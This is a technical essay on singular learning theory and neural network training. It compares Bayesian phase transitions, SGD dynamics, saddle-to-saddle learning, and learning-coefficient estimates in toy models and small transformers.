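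The essay concludes that no choice of cutoff makes the singular prediction accurate even to leading order. It does not give the full calculation, and factoring one matrix is only a rough model of how a network learns. But the lack of a gap fits the Pythia measurements described earlier, where the number of constrained directions kept growing at finer resolutions.

### When the number of parameters grows with the data

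Singular learning theory fixes the network and lets n grow without bound. Large networks often have more parameters than training examples, so they may be far from this limit. Watanabe acknowledges that even a huge sample is far from infinite for a deep network. The essay adds that the sample size needed to guarantee that the formula holds could, at worst, grow exponentially with the number of parameters, but that such cases often don't occur in practice.

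Statistical physicists have long used another limit, in which n and the number of parameters N grow together at a fixed ratio. A classic example is the perceptron with binary weights. A "teacher" has N weights, each +1 or −1, and labels an input by the sign of its weighted sum. A "student" of the same form learns from n labeled examples. With a uniform prior, the posterior is spread evenly over all students that label every example correctly.

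There are about exp(N H(q)) students with a share q of their weights wrong, where H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q). Each new example eliminates a student with probability θ/π, where cos θ = 1 − 2q. Multiplying the initial number by the chance of surviving n examples gives the expected number of survivors:

exp{N H(q) + n log(1 − θ/π)}

Both terms are proportional to N when the ratio n/N is fixed. The table shows when this expected number falls below one.

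| Wrong weights | New inputs misclassified | Ratio n/N |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.85 |
| 15% | 25% | 1.45 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

Students very close to the teacher disappear early, because there are few of them and even a student with 1% of its weights wrong misclassifies 6% of inputs. The last students to disappear misclassify about a quarter of new inputs. Once they are gone, only the teacher remains, and the error drops straight to zero.

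Using the average number of weight settings that fit the data overstates the threshold, because rare data sets leave an enormous number of them. Géza Györgyi calculated in 1990 that the transition for a typical data set comes at about 1.25 examples per weight, so a perceptron with 1,000 binary weights needs about 1,250 examples. With continuous weights, the error declines smoothly instead of dropping suddenly.

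This transition comes from a competition between fit and the number of available students, and it is sharp because N is large. The learning coefficient plays no part, because a perceptron with N binary weights has finitely many settings and the volume law gives λ = 0 for all of them.

Work on wider networks has found similar jumps. In 2025, Jean Barbier, Francesco Camilli and colleagues analyzed a two-layer network whose width grows in proportion to the input dimension d. The number of examples, n, grows in proportion to d², so it is comparable to the number of parameters. When n/d² is low, the optimal Bayesian student learns only certain combinations of the teacher's weights, and its error falls slowly. Beyond a critical ratio, its hidden units begin to match individual units of the teacher, and the error falls faster. The change is discontinuous, although practical algorithms may not easily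 find the better solution.

Both theories compare the free energies of phases, and in both, a phase with more available settings can be favored over a more accurate one until there is enough data. But they predict different critical sample sizes. Suppose a larger network needs ten times as many extra constrained parameters for the same reduction in loss. In the proportional limit, the critical sample size grows tenfold. In singular learning theory with equal constants, it grows by more because of the logarithm, about fourteenfold in the earlier two-unit example.

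The penalty for a single parameter with curvature κ is ½ log(1 + nκ), which can explain this difference. If each parameter's curvature shrinks as 1/N in wider networks, its penalty depends only on n/N. The formula's ½ log n is then a poor approximation unless n is much larger than N, and the formula omits constants that are as important as the terms it includes.

The theories also cover different cases. Calculations in the proportional limit usually describe a typical teacher and random inputs, and they need assumptions about both. Singular learning theory applies to any fixed truth that meets its conditions, but only when n is large enough.

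The essay describes another difference in networks that learn modular addition, or adding remainders. In a wide-network analysis of this task, each neuron's weights are distributed almost independently and identically under the posterior. The leading part of the free energy is then a sum over neurons, and its coefficient is a numerical integral that needn't be rational, unlike λ, which always is. The essay reports that experiments agree with this analysis, and it therefore recommends treating estimates of λ as thermodynamic measurements, like heat capacity, which can be informative even when no singularity explains them.

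### Skalse's criticism

Even if the formula is accurate, it may explain less about learning than it seems to. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse argues that a small λ does not by itself explain why neural networks generalize well. Which functions a learner tends to learn depends on its prior and on how its parameters map to functions. The general theory does not imply that functions with low λ are the ones people would consider simple, or the ones that occur in the world.

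Skalse's example is a model of fourth-degree polynomials with 15 parameters. The constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to the coefficient of x⁴, which is a product of five. Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit the data point x = 1, y = 1. Skalse claimed that x⁴ has the lower λ and that the learner would therefore prefer the more complicated function.

This example doesn't work. One commenter objected that the constant function has more free directions than Skalse allowed. A single data point constrains only the sum of the five coefficients, so λ is 1/2 at every exact fit. If the inputs are varied enough to determine all five coefficients, λ is 5/2 whether the true function is 1 or x⁴. The constant function then has a multiplicity of 11, compared with 7 for x⁴, and the higher multiplicity favors it. The general argument still holds, because the model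 with the random lookup table described earlier does give the complicated function a lower λ.

Daniel Murfet replied by separating two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than examples can generalize at all. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering this, subject to doubts about the large-sample limit, the variance condition and the link between Bayesian learning and SGD. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on real data. Murfet agreed that the theory does not answer it, and said some expository writing had given readers the wrong impression. Skalse accepted this as an accurate account of the criticism.

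Patrick Foré of the University of Amsterdam disputed the claim that the theory ignores the map from parameters to functions, since λ is calculated from that map together with the truth and the prior. He is right, but this doesn't settle Skalse's main question, because predicting which functions a network favors still requires calculating or measuring λ for that network.

Another commenter suggested a partial link between low λ and simplicity. If a network with three hidden units generated the data, a network with four has one more than it needs, which adds free directions and lowers λ. The larger network therefore learns data from a smaller network more easily. Skalse replied that this helps only if small networks describe the world well. Skalse still expects low λ to go with simplicity in real neural networks, but regards this as an assumption that does not follow from the theorems.

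Skalse's other objection to relying on the infinite-data limit is that classical learning theory already shows that a learner with a suitably limited class of functions will generalize given enough data, so the puzzle is why networks do well with relatively little. Another reply noted that real networks perform far better than the classical bounds guarantee, and Skalse agreed that the bounds are not very informative when data are limited.

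None of this rules out the posterior switching between phases. Skalse considers the theory a good candidate for explaining such shifts, and Murfet thinks it is more promising for explaining them than for explaining generalization.

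## From sample size to training time

The free energy formula describes a posterior that conditions on more and more examples. It is a theorem under Watanabe's conditions, but no comparable theorem covers SGD. In the 2024 podcast *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet told Filan that the move from this process to SGD had no rigorous justification. Researchers could assume that the two processes are similar, predict stages in training, and check whether they occur. In November 2026, Elliott and colleagues still called the exact relationship between the two an open challenge.

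### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues turned the assumed similarity into a definite conjecture. They define a dynamical transition from α to β as one in which a training run's parameters are near the critical point α at one time and near the critical point β later, without meeting another critical point in between. If there is a Bayesian phase transition between the same two phases, it is the dynamical transition's Bayesian antecedent. The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that the dynamical transitions encountered in neural network training have Bayesian antecedents. Before stating it, Chen and colleagues say that this seems reasonable for "many" dynamical transitions, so they may allow exceptions.

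The antecedent only has to be a local transition, so a third phase may hold nearly all the posterior mass at that sample size.

The hypothesis mainly rules out transitions in which the loss drops but λ does not rise. Suppose a training run moved from a phase with loss 0.10 and λ = 6 to one with loss 0.05 and λ = 4. If the constants are equal, the second phase has the lower free energy at every n, so the move has no antecedent. A prior that favored the first phase strongly enough could still create one, as with the two coins.

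If the loss falls and λ rises, a crossing almost always exists at some n, and the hypothesis doesn't restrict which n. A test on a real network therefore only checks whether λ rises when the loss drops. Any theory in which training moves from simple solutions to complex ones would pass the same test.

The polygon experiments show that the connection between transitions in sample size and transitions in training can be loose. Chen and colleagues trained their networks on 1,000 examples, and some runs moved from the ordinary pentagon to the pentagon with one positive bias. According to the formula, the ordinary pentagon should still be about 30 times as probable at n = 1,000, so training moved to the less probable phase. The antecedent of this move, where the pentagon with a positive bias becomes the more probable phase, comes only at about n = 1,600, which is larger than the training set.

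At n = 1,000, the formula gives the hexagon about 1,700 times the probability of the pentagon, but Chen and colleagues never saw a training run move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest that the move may be possible but very unlikely at any given step.

This is consistent with the hypothesis, which does not require every Bayesian transition to occur in training. It also does not predict when a transition happens in training, or whether transitions occur in the same order as their Bayesian antecedents. Later Bayesian transitions must reduce the loss by less per unit increase in λ, and the observed order matched the Bayesian one in this respect. The transition from a square with one positive bias to the pentagon reduced the loss by about 0.018 per unit, compared with 0.005 for the next transition.

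Chen and colleagues list eight dynamical transitions in the six-feature model, and their free energy curves suggest antecedents for six. The other two are between very degenerate variants of the square, and the predicted critical sample sizes for these two are so small that a slight error in λ or in the constants could remove the crossing.

### Barriers between phases

A region's posterior probability does not depend on whether training can reach it, but SGD has to move through parameter space to get there. If every path from one phase to another passes through parameters with higher loss, SGD may never reach the second phase, even if that phase has higher posterior probability.

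Statistical physics gives a rough estimate of the delay. When a process moves downhill with random noise, the expected time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with the barrier's height relative to the noise. If the process samples the posterior for n examples, that height is n times the barrier in average loss. A barrier of 0.02 in average loss multiplies the waiting time by about 7 at n = 100 and by about 485 million at n = 1,000. More data therefore increases the posterior probability of the accurate phase but also makes that phase harder to reach.

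This kind of trapping made the polygon sampler fail at n = 4,000. A training run can get stuck in the same way, like water that stays liquid above its boiling point.

### Three ways to relate n to training

Elliott and colleagues take the sample size n to be the number of episodes the learner has seen. Their agents collect B new episodes at each step, so n = BS after S steps. The data set contains every episode so far, together with the policy that produced it. Because old episodes came from old policies, the posterior reweights each episode by the ratio of its probability under the policy being evaluated to its probability under the policy that produced it.

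In this setting n does grow during training, but the training algorithm uses the data differently. Each step takes its gradient from the latest batch alone, and earlier episodes affect it only through the current parameters. Elliott and colleagues offer the count as the closest available match and draw only qualitative predictions from it. Regret should fall suddenly between plateaus, and λ should rise at each drop.

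The learning rate is one obstacle to a more exact correspondence between sample size and training time. Halving a small learning rate roughly doubles the number of steps, and therefore examples, that SGD needs to reach the same point, but a critical sample size does not depend on any learning rate.

The count is even harder to defend when training reuses its data. In the polygon runs, SGD used each of the 1,000 examples 4,500 times. If we counted every use, n would be 4.5 million and the posterior would be proportional to exp(−4,500,000 L_n(w)), where L_n is still the average over the same 1,000 examples. This is the posterior for 1,000 examples at inverse temperature β = 4,500, which greatly amplifies the chance features of the sample.

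Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, explicitly decline to equate sample size with training time. They study networks that fit a fixed training set early and generalize much later. In their account, λ determines which of several solutions with near-zero training loss the posterior weights most heavily, while the optimizer's dynamics determine when SGD moves between them.

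This is the more cautious position, but it conflicts with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with higher λ to a generalizing solution with lower λ. If the two have equal loss and equal constants, the generalizing solution has more posterior weight at every n, so there is no Bayesian transition between them. There is still no transition if population loss is used, because the generalizing solution then has both lower loss and lower λ. On their account, grokking would be an exception to the hypothesis unless the constants favor the memorizing solution.

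*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* takes the remaining approach, which treats the neighborhood of each checkpoint w* as a separate "local Bayesian model" and involves no claim about how the weights move during training. Researchers use the same construction to estimate λ, with the quadratic penalty acting as a prior centered on the checkpoint.

Each checkpoint has its own prior here, so comparing two checkpoints is not the same as comparing one Bayesian learner at two sample sizes. The method can show how the geometry around the parameters changes during training, but it cannot predict which region training will enter next, because the prior keeps the samples near the current one.

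### What noisy gradient descent can explain

The main argument for a deeper link is that SGD resembles a process that samples a posterior. The Langevin diffusion moves a point X downhill on a loss V while random noise pushes it around:

dX = −β ∇V(X) dt + √2 dB

Here B is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. In the long run, the time the process spends in a region is proportional to the integral of exp(−βV) over that region. With V = L_n and β = n, this long-run distribution is the posterior under a uniform prior.

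SGD also combines a downhill pull with noise, because the gradient on a small batch differs randomly from the gradient on the full data set. Cullen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that Langevin dynamics or a tempered posterior often approximates SGD with a constant step size. Levine mentions that Khan and Rue derive SGD and many other optimizers as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule.

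However, the Langevin comparison does not equate training time with sample size. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) models SGD with uniform noise and finds that β corresponds to 1/η, where η is the learning rate. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles β. The long-run distribution does not depend on the number of steps, so a run that had already reached it would show no further stages unless the learning rate or the data changed.

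Larsson's main result concerns movement among settings with zero loss. The loss a²b⁴ from the earlier table is a simple case. It is zero when a = 0, where λ is 1/2 unless b is also 0, and when b = 0, where λ is 1/4.

Suppose the process starts on the line a = 0 with b = 1. Noise keeps pushing a slightly away from zero, which gives the loss a slope in the b direction. This slope pulls b toward zero, where the valley of low loss is wider. When β is large, a quickly reaches a balance between noise and slope in which βV averages 1/2. Since the drift in b is −4βV/b, its average is −2/b, so the pull toward zero grows from 2 at b = 1 to 20 at b = 0.1. The process soon reaches the line b = 0 and, in the limit of large β, stays there.

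For any analytic loss, Larsson divides the zero-loss set into parts according to λ and multiplicity. The limiting process he derives is strongly biased toward the more singular parts, those with lower λ or, at equal λ, higher multiplicity. It should end in the most singular part it can reach without leaving the zero-loss set. Through this mechanism, noise could favor degenerate solutions without anyone computing a posterior.

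Larsson has not proved that the diffusion converges to this limiting process. The analysis also requires an analytic loss, which excludes many ReLU networks. It concerns the empirical loss on a fixed data set as the learning rate shrinks, whereas Watanabe's theory concerns the population loss as n grows. Larsson leaves the connection between the two open.

The noise lowers λ while the loss stays at zero, whereas the transitions in the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis normally raise λ while the loss falls. Larsson's result may help explain a slow drift toward simplicity on a plateau, such as the gradual decline in estimated λ that Elliott and colleagues saw in their agents' final phase, but it does not explain why training leaves a plateau for a more complex solution.

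### Where the Langevin comparison breaks down

SGD's noise varies across parameter space. With squared error, the gradient for one example is proportional to the network's error on that example. When a network fits every training example exactly, all these gradients are zero, so SGD stops moving whichever batch it uses. A Langevin process at the same point would keep moving along the zero-loss set.

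Larsson acknowledges that the method does not immediately extend to such noise, and is particularly interested in noise that follows the curvature of the loss. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) modeled noise whose strength depends on the direction and on the current parameters. They found that the noise affecting each feature is strongest before the network has completely learned that feature. The noise indicates how far learning has progressed but does not fundamentally change the sequence of stages.

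Training may also fail to reach its long-run distribution. Even the polygon sampler, which was designed to explore a posterior, could get stuck. Ordinary training is not designed for this, and nothing guarantees that it crosses the barriers between phases before it ends. Its current parameters can therefore depend on where it started and which path it took, neither of which affects a posterior.

### Steps without a posterior

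Deep linear networks show that training can proceed in sudden steps for reasons unrelated to Bayesian learning. The smallest example has two weights, v and w, and computes f(x) = vwx. If the true function is sx and the inputs have average square 1, half the mean squared error is

L = ½(s − vw)²

*On the loss landscape of the linear neural network* (2026) describes this landscape for s = 1. The minima form a hyperbola, vw = 1. The origin is a saddle, a critical point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

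Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes the weights at the rates

dv/dt = w(s − vw), dw/dt = v(s − vw)

Now let a = vw be the strength of the connection from input to output. By the product rule, da/dt = (v² + w²)(s − a). The squares v² and w² grow at the same rate, so if v and w start equal, they stay equal and v² + w² is always 2a. This gives

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

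When a is near zero, it grows in proportion to its own size, so a very small a takes a long time to become noticeable. Growth then speeds up, and slows to a stop as a approaches s. From a starting value a₀, the connection reaches half its final strength at time log(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s), which is later when the initial weights are smaller. The rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength takes about 2.2/s, however small the initial weights are.

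The loaded coin's posterior probability followed the same S-shaped curve. A stronger prior for the fair coin made the rise start later but not take longer. A long wait followed by a quick change in a training run is therefore not evidence that the run is following a posterior.

A larger linear network can learn several connections, or modes. Levine describes Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's solution for uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. Each mode corresponds to one singular value s of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. If the initial weights line up with the singular vectors of that matrix, every mode follows its own copy of the equation above.

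The table shows three modes that all start at a₀ = 0.00000001. The last column gives the critical sample size at which a Bayesian learner would add each mode. These sample sizes come from comparing linear networks with zero, one, two and three hidden units, all with 100 inputs, 100 outputs, noise of variance 1 and equal constants. The formula for two-matrix networks gives λ values of 0, 99.5, 198 and 295.5, respectively.

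| Mode strength s | Loss saved | Time at 10% | Time at 50% | Time at 90% | Critical sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 11,600 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 37 | 42 | 48 | 53,600 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 70 | 81 | 92 | 242,000 |

During training, the excess loss stays near 0.105, drops to 0.025, levels off again, drops to 0.005, and then falls to zero. The training equations use exact correlations, which is equivalent to having unlimited data. A posterior with unlimited data would contain all three modes from the start.

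Both processes add the modes in the same order, but with different spacing. Halving s roughly doubles the training time, because the rate of learning is proportional to s. Halving s also multiplies the critical sample size by about 4.5, because the loss saved is proportional to s². In this example, no constant learning rate makes the number of examples seen match the posterior's n at all three transitions.

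The two processes also respond to different changes. Doubling the numbers of inputs and outputs would more than double the critical sample sizes but leave the training times unchanged, for the same a₀ and s. Smaller initial weights would delay training without affecting the posterior. These differences do not contradict the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which is not about timing.

Researchers have confirmed much of this picture without assuming such a convenient start. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, reports that every local minimum of a deep linear network is global and that all other critical points are saddles. In a pattern called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, training passes close to these saddles one after another and adds modes from largest to smallest.

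The pattern depends on small initial weights. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) showed that a very wide network starts close to a saddle if its initial weights are small enough, but close to a global minimum and far from any saddle if they are large. They conjectured that training from extremely small weights visits saddles of increasing rank, and proved a theorem about the path between the first two.

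*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves for the two-layer case that the wait near each saddle grows logarithmically as the initial weights shrink, that the move to the next saddle is quick, and that the network contains only the largest modes on each plateau. For a simplified type of linear network, *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) predicts which saddles training visits and when it jumps between them. These predictions do not involve a posterior.

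Similar stages occur outside linear networks. Levine cites a proof by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz that they occur in two-layer networks learning functions that depend on only a few inputs. The wait before each stage depends on how many inputs the network must combine at once.

Chen and colleagues regard this work as compatible with their own. They note that their toy model reduces to a linear problem of this kind when the nonlinearity is removed and the features are given different importance, and they suggest that singular learning theory could provide a general measure of the growing complexity. The critical points of the loss shape both the posterior and the path of training, so it is unsurprising that the same polygons appear in both. For the same reason, finding the same phases in both is weak evidence that the transitions are related.

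### Complexity at a saddle

The two theories are hard to compare on deep linear networks because the local learning coefficient is defined at a local minimum, while the plateaus before the last one lie at saddles. In the two-weight network, for example, about half of the settings near the origin have lower loss than the origin. Their volume does not shrink as the tolerance goes to zero, so the usual definition gives no useful λ.

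The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis has the same problem, because Chen and colleagues assume that each phase has a point of lowest loss in its interior. The pentagon and the hexagon meet this condition locally, since no small move from them lowers the loss. A saddle cannot meet it, because some small moves from a saddle do lower the loss.

In September 2026, Levine included this among the open problems in *Math for AI Safety*, under the name "Opposing staircases". The problem is to find the right measure of complexity at the saddle where a deep linear network has learned its k largest modes, compute it, and prove or refute that it rises at each step as the loss falls. Levine suggests one candidate, based on the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's loss, above or below.

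The two-weight network is small enough to test this candidate by hand. Near the origin, the loss differs from its value at the saddle by about svw, so the relevant settings are those with |vw| below roughly ε/s. Their area shrinks like ε log(1/ε), which gives an exponent of 1. At the minimum, the loss is quadratic in one direction and flat in the other, so λ = 1/2. The candidate therefore falls from 1 to 1/2 as the network learns its only mode.

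A related limit applies to larger networks. Near a saddle, the loss takes values both above and below the saddle's, so every short path from a higher point to a lower one must cross the band where the loss is within ε of the saddle's. The volume of this band is therefore at least proportional to ε, and the exponent cannot exceed 1. This means the exponent cannot keep rising over a long series of saddles, while the λ of the final minimum may be in the hundreds.

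Levine also proposes running the estimator of Lau and colleagues along a simulated staircase, since it can be run at any parameter setting. For the two-weight network, the quadratic formula that Ji and colleagues derived for this estimator predicts that the estimate rises from the saddle to the minimum. The curvatures at the saddle are s and −s, and the downward direction contributes negatively to the estimate. If nβs is half the restraint γ, the estimate is about −0.33 at the saddle and 0.25 at the minimum.

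This rise occurs because a downward direction disappears when the network learns the mode, so it doesn't require a Bayesian transition. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) reports the same kind of change in a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs trained by SGD. As the network learned each of its two modes, one or more curvatures changed from negative to positive. An estimated λ that rises when the loss drops could therefore reflect saddle-to-saddle dynamics alone.

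Another option is to ignore the modes that the network has not yet learned and use the λ of a network with exactly k hidden units, as in the last column of the table. This λ does rise with each mode. But it belongs to a smaller model and does not determine how much posterior mass the full network has near the saddle, where lower-loss settings are always close by. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a solution to Levine's problem.

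## Rising complexity during training

In Chen and colleagues' training runs, the loss fell in steps, and the estimated λ jumped up at each step. They call this pattern "opposing staircases." Other researchers have since looked for it in transformers and in reinforcement learning.

### The polygon network under SGD

Chen and colleagues ran two sets of training experiments on their six-feature network, both with 1,000 examples. In the first set, each run began at a variant of the square solution plus a little random noise. They chose this start so that training would quickly reach high-loss solutions and leave room for transitions. Every 30 passes through the data, they estimated λ at the current parameters with a short Langevin chain.

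Only seven or eight of the 30 runs made a transition between known solutions. Most of these transitions were between variants of the square. In some variants, a strongly negative bias switches off one or more corners, so the network ignores those features. In others, an unused feature has a positive bias. One typical run started at a square with one dead corner and two positive biases, moved to a square with one positive bias, and ended at the pentagon. The estimated λ jumped up at every transition.

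The second set had 400 runs of 5,000 passes each, starting from random samples of the posterior for n = 100, which are often far from any known solution. The runs still spent most of their time on plateaus at the loss values of the catalogued solutions, and plateaus with lower loss had higher estimates of λ. The polygons therefore don't appear only because training starts near a square. But a posterior for 100 examples already favors simple solutions with high loss, so neither set shows what happens from ordinary random weights.

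The estimates were rough, and for the most degenerate squares they were negative. Chen and colleagues kept the sampler settings fixed because they could not know in advance which solutions a run would visit. They argue that the ranking of the solutions is still correct.

### A move that came early

Some runs moved from the ordinary pentagon to the pentagon with one positive bias, although the formula still gives odds of about 30 to 1 in favor of the ordinary pentagon at n = 1,000.

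The paper's values for loss, λ and the prior give the condition for the posterior to make the same move:

0.00694 n = 1.5 log n + 0.0035

The solution is n = 1,594. Chen and colleagues plot eight runs from the first set, and none of them includes this move, so it presumably comes from the 400 runs in the second set.

SGD makes this transition because doing so lowers the loss. If the sixth vector is zero and its bias is a positive number b, the average loss changes by b² − b/6, which falls until b reaches 1/12. Once the bias is even slightly above zero, gradient descent raises it to 1/12, regardless of the volume of parameter settings that the network gives up. No run moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, which would require the network to grow a sixth vector and rotate the other five. No small step in that direction lowers the loss.

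The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is consistent with the early move, since it does not specify the n at which the phases must change places. But someone who knew only the formula's posterior for the 1,000 training examples would have predicted a move in the opposite direction.

The formula is unlikely to be wrong about n = 1,000 by chance. To close the gap, the ignored feature's average value in the training set would have to be more than 2.5 standard deviations above its expected value, which happens in fewer than one data set in a hundred.

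The constants that the formula omits are a better candidate. As with the hexagon, the omitted factors of 2π lower the second pentagon's relative free energy by 2.76. That alone lowers the crossing to about n = 1,120 and the odds at n = 1,000 to 2 to 1. Including a rough estimate of the curvatures brings the crossing below n = 1,000. But if the sampler's likelihood included the factor ½ discussed earlier, the crossing without these constants would be at about n = 3,500. The case therefore doesn't support a close match between training and the posterior, though it is weak evidence against one.

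### Stages in small transformers

The polygon network has 18 parameters. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout training in two larger networks. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two attention layers, trained on ordinary text. The other, with about 50,000 parameters, learned linear regression "in context". Each of its inputs is a short list of pairs (x, y) generated by a hidden linear rule, and the network must predict the next y. The rule changes with every list, so the network has to work it out from the pairs.

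Nobody knows the solutions of these networks in advance, so Hoogland and colleagues started from the estimated λ instead. They smoothed its curve, marked the points where it briefly levelled off, and treated the intervals between those points as stages. Then they checked whether the network's behavior or internal structure changed during each stage.

| Network | Training steps | What the network learned | Estimated λ |
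|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0–900 | Which token tends to follow which | Rose |
| Language model | 900–6,500 | Common short sequences, using token positions | Rose |
| Language model | 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token | Fell |
| Language model | 8,500–17,000 | Heads that find and continue repeated text | Rose |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | The best guess that ignores the context | Rose |
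| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Inferring the rule from the context | Rose |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Better on typical inputs, worse on extreme ones | Fell |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | More of the same | Fell |

Each network also had a final stage in which Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change.

Several of the matches are close. At the end of the language model's first stage, its predictions came within 0.3 nats (units of log loss) of the best possible score for a predictor that sees only the current token. Removing token position information made no difference until step 900, after which it made the predictions worse.

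Between steps 6,500 and 17,000, the model developed an induction circuit. One attention head records which token came before each token, and a later head uses this to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. In a passage from a Harry Potter novel, for instance, the model became better at completing the name "Dursley" after its first appearance.

When each network was trained with five random seeds, the first four stages of the language model and all five stages of the regression network appeared every time.

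In the language model, however, only λ forms a staircase. The loss declines smoothly and does not clearly show the boundaries between stages, whereas two of the four boundaries are clearly visible in the regression network's loss. The location of a boundary also depends on the amount of smoothing, on how flat the curve must be to count as level, and on the use of a logarithmic time axis. The changes in behavior are measured separately, which limits the error these choices could introduce. The result is evidence that changes in λ coincide with changes in the network, but it provides much less evidence about sudden drops in loss.

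### When λ falls

The stages in which λ fell are the main exceptions to the rule that complexity rises. In the regression network, these stages last 280,000 steps, seven times as long as the two rising stages combined.

Hoogland and colleagues partly explain the stages in which λ fell. During these stages, many weights in the network's last normalization layer, which rescales the signals before the output, shrank to zero. The network's prediction then depended on only a few dimensions, and changes to many other parameters stopped affecting the output, which should lower λ. They suggest that the fall in the language model may come from interactions between attention heads, but they have not found the mechanism.

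The falls in λ are a problem for the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. The regression network kept improving on typical inputs while its λ fell, and a change to a solution that is both more accurate and simpler has no Bayesian antecedent if the constants are equal. A defender could answer that a change lasting tens of thousands of steps is a drift within one phase, not a dynamical transition. That is reasonable, but the hypothesis would then not apply to most of this training run.

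Theories of saddle-to-saddle dynamics also describe networks that only become more complex. Hoogland and colleagues say that no current theory of how networks develop accounts for the stages in which complexity falls, and they call a full account an open problem.

It is also unclear what the estimator measures. A network midway through training is usually not at a local minimum, and Hoogland and colleagues admit it is surprising that the estimates are stable at all. The estimates rely on a strong restraint, which limits their resolution. By the quadratic formula given earlier, the estimates for the language model count only directions with curvature above roughly 5 to 9 (the paper gives two values for the restraint), and those for the regression network count only directions with curvature above about 1.

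For the regression network, a comparison with the Hessian suggests that the estimates do not just follow the steepness of the loss. From about step 20,000, the largest curvatures shrank while the estimated λ still rose, and from about step 120,000 they grew while λ fell. The Hessian measures revealed only one of the four boundaries.

In the billion-parameter Pythia model, plain curvature did better. Ji and colleagues found that changes in a component's total curvature between checkpoints correlated with changes in its importance for bracket matching (median partial rank correlation 0.51). Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it is weak evidence of when a particular component learned its function.

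### A general solution that gives way

In-context regression also allows a more demanding test, because researchers can write down two of its solutions exactly. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 2.65 million parameters on a fixed set of M tasks. Each task is a hidden rule given by a list of eight numbers, and each training sequence uses one task picked at random.

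A network can predict as if the hidden rule were any list of eight numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The best predictor under that assumption is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. It works equally well on tasks that were not in the network's training data.

The network can instead memorize the M tasks. It then compares the pairs in the context with each memorized task and averages the tasks, giving more weight to those that fit better. This specialized solution always has lower loss on the training distribution, but its advantage shrinks as M grows, and it fails on new tasks.

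Carroll and colleagues trained networks on M tasks, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768, and one network on unlimited tasks, each for 150,000 steps. To see which solution a network was using, they measured its loss on new tasks and compared its predictions with those of the two ideal predictors.

- **Very few tasks.** The networks went directly to the specialized solution.
- **16 to 128 tasks.** They first approached ridge regression and then turned away from it toward the specialized solution. Their loss on new tasks fell and later rose again.
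- **182 or 256 tasks.** They ended somewhere between the two solutions and were still improving slowly.
- **362 tasks or more.** They went to ridge regression and stayed there.

The free energy formula may explain the detour through ridge regression. With few tasks, memorizing them is both more accurate and simpler than ridge regression, so nothing delays it. With more tasks, memorizing is still more accurate but also more complex, so a learner that weighs loss against λ should use ridge regression first and switch later. When M is very large, memorizing lowers the loss so little that the switch comes very late.

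The estimates of λ partly support this. Among networks that ended at the specialized solution, λ rose with M and passed the value for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the detour began. This is better evidence than another pair of staircases, because the same measurement accounts for both the detour and its absence. Above 32 tasks, λ unexpectedly stopped rising, which Carroll and colleagues take as a sign that the networks had not fully learned the specialized solution.

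These estimates come from different networks at the end of training. The evidence from within a single run is less clear. For some of the smaller values of M in the detour range, λ jumped at about the time the network moved away from ridge regression, but for the larger values the jump was weak or missing. In all the networks, λ also declined late in training, much as in the earlier regression experiment, and that decline may have hidden the effect.

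#### The timing

Taking n to be the number of sequences seen gives an answer that is wrong by a wide margin, even though every training sequence in this experiment was new.

The network with 128 tasks came closest to ridge regression at step 14,700, after about 15 million sequences. A rough calculation from the definitions of the two predictors shows that the specialized predictor's mean squared error is at least 0.5 lower than ridge regression's. The posterior would still favor ridge regression at n = 15 million only if the specialized solution's λ were higher by more than 450,000, which is a third of the largest λ possible for a network of this size. If the difference were 1,000, the posterior would switch to the specialized solution at about 20,000 sequences, and the network had trained on that many within its first 20 steps.

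Carroll and colleagues make no such quantitative claim. They describe an unknown principle of "dynamic internal model selection" that resembles the Bayesian one and in which loss and λ play leading roles. The calculation shows that the resemblance must be loose, because training stays at the general solution for hundreds of times as many examples as the posterior does, even if both pass through the two solutions in the same order.

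#### Why the detour sometimes never ends

The networks with 362 or more tasks are harder for the Bayesian account to explain. The specialized solution always has lower loss, so the account predicts that every network will eventually adopt it, but these networks never did.

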